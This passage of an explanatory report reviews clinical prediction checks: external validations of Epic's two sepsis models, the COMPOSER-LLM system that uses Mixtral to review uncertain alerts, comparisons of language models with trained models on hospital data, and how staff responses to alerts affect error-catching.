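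A checker of this kind needs access to the language model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide. It is also not independent of the language model. If Qwen's activations have lost the word "not" from a sentence, the classifier can't recover the word, because it never receives the document. It can only learn that the activations resemble those behind earlier mistakes, and a confident misreading may produce activations much like those of a correct reading. A DeBERTa classifier that receives both the document and the extracted value could detect the error, though it would have weaknesses of its own. Chao and colleagues compared several ways of combining the layers but didn't test them against a separate model of this kind.

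A classifier that reads a language model's activations has to be retrained when the model changes. The new model's activations have different meanings, and often a different number of values, so the old weights no longer apply. The old labels don't carry over either, because they record which of the old model's answers were wrong. REDD would need another 200 labelled entries for each query, even though its FDA queries produce tables of about 100 rows on average. A classifier that uses only text can keep running after the change, but its catch rate on the new model's mistakes is unknown until someone measures it.

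## Sepsis alerts and clinical prediction: when the statistical model is the weaker one

A trained model can also catch a far smaller share of cases than advertised on its first day at a new hospital, even if nobody has changed the model. The best-documented case is a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so a few hours' warning would be valuable. A hospital could also use such a program to check whether a language model's summary of a patient had left out the risk of sepsis, but only if the program was reliable.

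### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals, released its first sepsis model in 2018. It was a logistic regression that gave every patient a score from 0 to 100 and updated the score several times an hour. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it independently in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They used the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, and counted an alert when a score reached 6. The AUROC was 0.63. The published figures give these counts:

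| | Sepsis (2,552 stays) | No sepsis (35,903 stays) |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising an alert for 18% of all hospital stays, and only 12% of those alerts were right. It found 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic objected to the researchers' low threshold, which suits a team that wants to check many patients. Epic also said that the model would probably have caught those 183 patients, whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The second point is fair, since a warning is most useful when nobody has noticed the problem. The first is weaker, because a higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss even more cases, and the AUROC doesn't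 depend on the threshold.

The two sets of figures differ partly because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis and its onset differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals. Epic also dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model used antibiotic orders as a feature, so some of its apparent ability to predict sepsis came from doctors who already suspected it.

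*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured the size of this effect in 77,582 stays at the same hospital by removing the later predictions in two steps.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Catch rate | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
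| Only those before any sepsis-related test or treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays, so an alert in the bottom row was no more informative than picking a patient at random.

The first model's poor performance at Michigan was typical. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled eleven sets of results for that model and found AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72, with an average of 0.65.

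### How a new setting breaks a trained model

A statistical model learns how its features related to the outcome in the place and period its training data came from. Suppose doctors at the training hospital order antibiotics mainly when they suspect an infection, and the model gives those orders a large weight. At another hospital, surgeons may give antibiotics to every patient before an operation. The model applies the same weight there, so surgical patients without infections get high scores.

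A model's performance also depends on the mix of patients. The first Epic model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, cancer and patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A different mix of patients contributed to the appendicitis system's drop in performance between its two German hospitals.

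A hospital's mix of patients can change within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, and the total number of alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Cancelled operations had left the hospitals with sicker patients on average, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct, but the study didn't measure accuracy.

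A sepsis model's measured performance can depend on how sepsis is defined. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared one set of scores from Epic's newer model with three standard definitions. Depending on the definition, the number of sepsis cases among 198,494 hospital visits ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94.

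One defence is for a model to give no score when a case is unlike its training data. COMPOSER, a sepsis predictor from the University of California San Diego, marks such cases "indeterminate", as Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) describe in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*. This should help with faulty data and unusual patients, but it is less likely to help when a familiar value changes meaning, because a routine antibiotic order looks the same in the record as one for a suspected infection.

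### Epic's second model

Epic replaced the logistic regression with boosted trees in 2022 and adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. Hospitals can retrain the new model on data from their own past patients.

The updated sepsis model is better than the old one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 visits to four US health systems, all of which had retrained the new version. The new version's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. It was still 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions made before doctors ordered antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test. When thresholds were set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

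The higher AUROCs partly reflect patients who are easier to classify. The old model scored 0.63 in the 2021 study of hospital stays but 0.84 at one of these four health systems, two of which had mostly short emergency visits. Dutta and colleagues' results show the effect more directly. The new model's AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 over all visits, two-thirds of which were emergency visits that ended without admission, but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

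Hospitals also can't copy each other's alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. Michigan's 60% excludes the 30% of its sepsis cases that began within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available, because the model isn't reliable for them. Counting those cases as missed lowers Michigan's catch rate to about 42%.

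In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old model.

### A language model that reviews uncertain alerts

In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) in San Diego added Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model, to check the predictions of a statistical model called COMPOSER. COMPOSER is a neural network, but like the boosted trees in earlier cases, it makes one narrow prediction, the risk of sepsis in the next four hours. It uses vital signs, laboratory results and other structured data, but not the doctors' notes.

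The combined system, COMPOSER-LLM, works in five steps:

1. COMPOSER calculates a risk score every hour. A score above 0.75 triggers an alert without any review, and a score below 0.5 triggers nothing.
2. For scores in between, the program searches the notes for passages about each of some fifty signs, such as fever or low urine output.
3. Mixtral answers whether each sign is present. It does this three times, and the majority answer counts.
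4. A calculator uses these answers to rank 19 conditions, namely severe sepsis and 18 others that can resemble it, such as heart failure.
5. The system sends an alert if severe sepsis is among the top five and Mixtral also found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

The calculator in step 4 uses Bayes' rule and treats the signs as independent within each condition:

P(condition | signs) ∝ P(condition) × P(sign 1 | condition) × P(sign 2 | condition) × …

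In an invented example, 80% of patients with sepsis have a fever and 60% have low blood pressure, while the figures for dehydration are 10% and 60%. The calculator multiplies each pair, which gives 0.48 for sepsis and 0.06 for dehydration. If the two conditions are equally common, a patient with both signs has odds of 8 to 1 in favour of sepsis. Real signs tend to occur together, so the calculator may count much the same evidence twice.

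The researchers ran the system on live data in two emergency departments from May 1 to June 15, 2024. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | COMPOSER alone | COMPOSER-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases caught (of 139) | 98 | 98 |
| Patients with false alarms (of 615) | about 292 | about 70 |
| Flag precision | 25.1% | 58.2% |
| False alarms per day in a 20-bed unit | 16 | 4 |

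The way the researchers counted false alarms makes their result, removing three-quarters of them without losing any cases overall, look better than it was. The system sends an alert if sepsis is anywhere in the top five, but for patients without sepsis, they counted a false alarm only if sepsis ranked first. A patient without sepsis for whom it ranked third could set off an alert that is missing from the table.

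The reported catch rate is also too high, because the study included only patients whose COMPOSER score exceeded 0.5 at least once. Any patient with sepsis who always scored lower is not counted among the 139. Shashikumar and colleagues compare their results favourably with those of the first Epic model, but Wong and colleagues' 2021 study of that model had no such filter.

Two clinicians who co-wrote the study examined 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. The abstract reports this as 62% who "had bacterial infections", which is a stronger claim. The result is less surprising than it seems, because the system requires a suspected infection before it sends an alert in the uncertain range.

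For anyone building a similar check, the most useful finding may be that asking the language model directly for a diagnosis worked badly. When the researchers asked Mixtral whether a patient in the uncertain range had sepsis, the whole system caught only 34.4% of cases in the earlier test data, with a precision of 35.1%. When they used Mixtral only to find signs and the calculator to weigh them, the system caught 72.1% of cases, with a precision of 52.9%. Mixtral is now an old model, and a newer one might do much better when asked directly.

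### When each kind of model predicts better

COMPOSER-LLM benefits from information in the notes that the statistical model does not receive. Direct comparisons of the two kinds of model also suggest that the form of the data and the number of past cases available for training matter a great deal.

*Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with boosted trees on structured hospital records. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 large language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek's models, on records and notes. The table gives some of the AUROCs.

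| Task and data | Language model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge within a day, records | GPT-4 with examples: 0.64 | Boosted trees: 0.85 |
| Transfer to intensive care, records | GPT-4 with examples: 0.61 | Boosted trees: 0.89 |
| Death in hospital, records | GPT-4o with examples: 0.86 | AdaCare, all training data: 0.94 |
| Death in hospital, records | GPT-4o with examples: 0.86 | AdaCare, very little training data: 0.80 |
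| Death in hospital, first-day notes | DeepSeek-R1: 0.91 | GatorTron: 0.88 |

AdaCare is a neural network designed for hospital records. GatorTron is a smaller language model that the researchers trained for the task, like the DeBERTa classifiers in the previous section.

On structured records with plenty of training data, the trained models outperform language models by a wide margin. GPT-4's probabilities were also poor. Brown and colleagues measured them with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. In predicting intensive-care transfers, GPT-4 scored 0.219 when given no examples, and the boosted trees scored 0.042. Newer language models have narrowed the gap in ranking patients but not closed it. GPT-5's AUROC for death in hospital was 0.81 using the records alone.

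Newer language models now seem to do better than smaller trained models on clinical notes. ClinicRealm says in its abstract that they "decisively outperform" the smaller models. But each test set had 200 patients, and only 20 of those in the first-day notes test died, so the margin of error on each AUROC is roughly 0.09 either way. DeepSeek-R1's lead of 0.03 is therefore uncertain, even after allowing for both models being tested on the same patients. Leading language models also scored up to 0.98 on discharge summaries, but doctors write those after the outcome, so that test measures how well a model classifies completed cases.

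GPT-5 was worse at predicting whether a patient would return within 30 days when it had both the notes and the records than when it had only the notes. Its AUROC was 0.86 from the notes, 0.66 from the records and 0.74 from both together. Using a separate statistical model for the records avoids this drop in performance, provided that the two predictions are then combined sensibly.

With very few past cases, language models predict better than statistical models, even on structured data. Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 the same 10, 20 or 50 labelled cases as several trained models, including logistic regression and boosted trees. The models predicted death from sepsis, the spread of stomach cancer and the type of leukaemia. On average, the language models did better with fewer than 50 patients. With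 ten sepsis patients, the training data may contain only one death, which is too few for a statistical model to learn much from. A language model has already learned from medical text that a high lactate level is a bad sign. Bigan and Dufour work for a company, TinyPred. They chose datasets published after the language models' training data ended, so the models can't have memorised the answers.

DXplain, a program Massachusetts General Hospital first developed in 1984, ranks possible diagnoses using thousands of disease profiles. It isn't a trained model in the sense used here. Mass General Brigham's *Traditional Diagnostic Decision Support Systems Outperform Generative AI for Diagnosing Disease* reports that, with laboratory results, DXplain listed the right diagnosis in 72% of 36 cases, compared with 64% for ChatGPT and 58% for Gemini. Without laboratory results, the figures were 56%, 42%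 and 39%, and those differences weren't statistically significant. "Outperform" is a strong word for DXplain's lead over ChatGPT with laboratory results, which is about three patients, and current language models may well reverse the order. The finding more likely to last is that each kind of system found some diseases the other missed, which a useful second opinion needs to do.

### What staff do with an alert

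The benefit of a sepsis alert depends on how staff respond to it. At Michigan, nurses complained about too many sepsis alerts as COVID-19 spread, and the hospital switched them off in April 2020, after which the model no longer alerted staff to any cases, regardless of its AUROC.

The second Epic model could cause the same fatigue. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study found that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for some hours reduces interruptions but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

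Alerts can still help if staff respond well. Epic (2021) points to an independent study in which its warning system led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. After the San Diego hospitals started using the original COMPOSER live, in-hospital deaths from sepsis fell by a relative 17%, according to Shashikumar and colleagues. That was a quality-improvement project, so other changes may have contributed. Nobody has shown a comparable benefit for COMPOSER-LLM, because it ran without showing staff its alerts.

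The benefit of sepsis alerts is also limited by when they arrive. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians assessed descriptions of real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Many doctors would therefore already have started treatment by the time an alert arrived two hours before the patient met the definition, even though a validation study would count that alert as early.

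Doctors can also trust alerts too much. If they follow a wrong one, patients may get antibiotics they don't need, and the false alarm can be counted as a correct prediction. This can happen because Sepsis-3 studies infer a suspected infection from orders for a culture and antibiotics. If a patient's organs are failing for another reason and a doctor orders both because of the alert, the patient now meets the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the second model's accuracy, though sepsis rates at their four health systems didn't rise after the model was introduced.

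The same two habits, ignoring flags and relying on them, can cancel the benefit of checking a language model's output. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and staff would find 60 of these errors unaided. A check flags 80 of the errors, independently of which ones staff would notice, and staff recognise every flagged error they examine.

| What staff do | Errors found (of 100) |
|---|---|
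| Review everything, without the check | 60 |
| Review everything and examine every flag | 92 |
| Examine only the flagged outputs | 80 |
| Examine only half of the flagged outputs and nothing else | 40 |

In the last row, the hospital finds fewer errors than before it bought the check, although the check's catch rate is still 80%.

Accepting every flag without examining it can be worse still. If the check flags 80 of the 100 wrong recommendations and 90 of the 900 correct ones, staff who reverse every flagged yes-or-no answer will fix 80 errors and create 90, raising the total from 100 to 110. A validation study that compares flags with the right answers can't detect either problem, so a hospital also has to record what staff did after each flag and whether the final decision was right.
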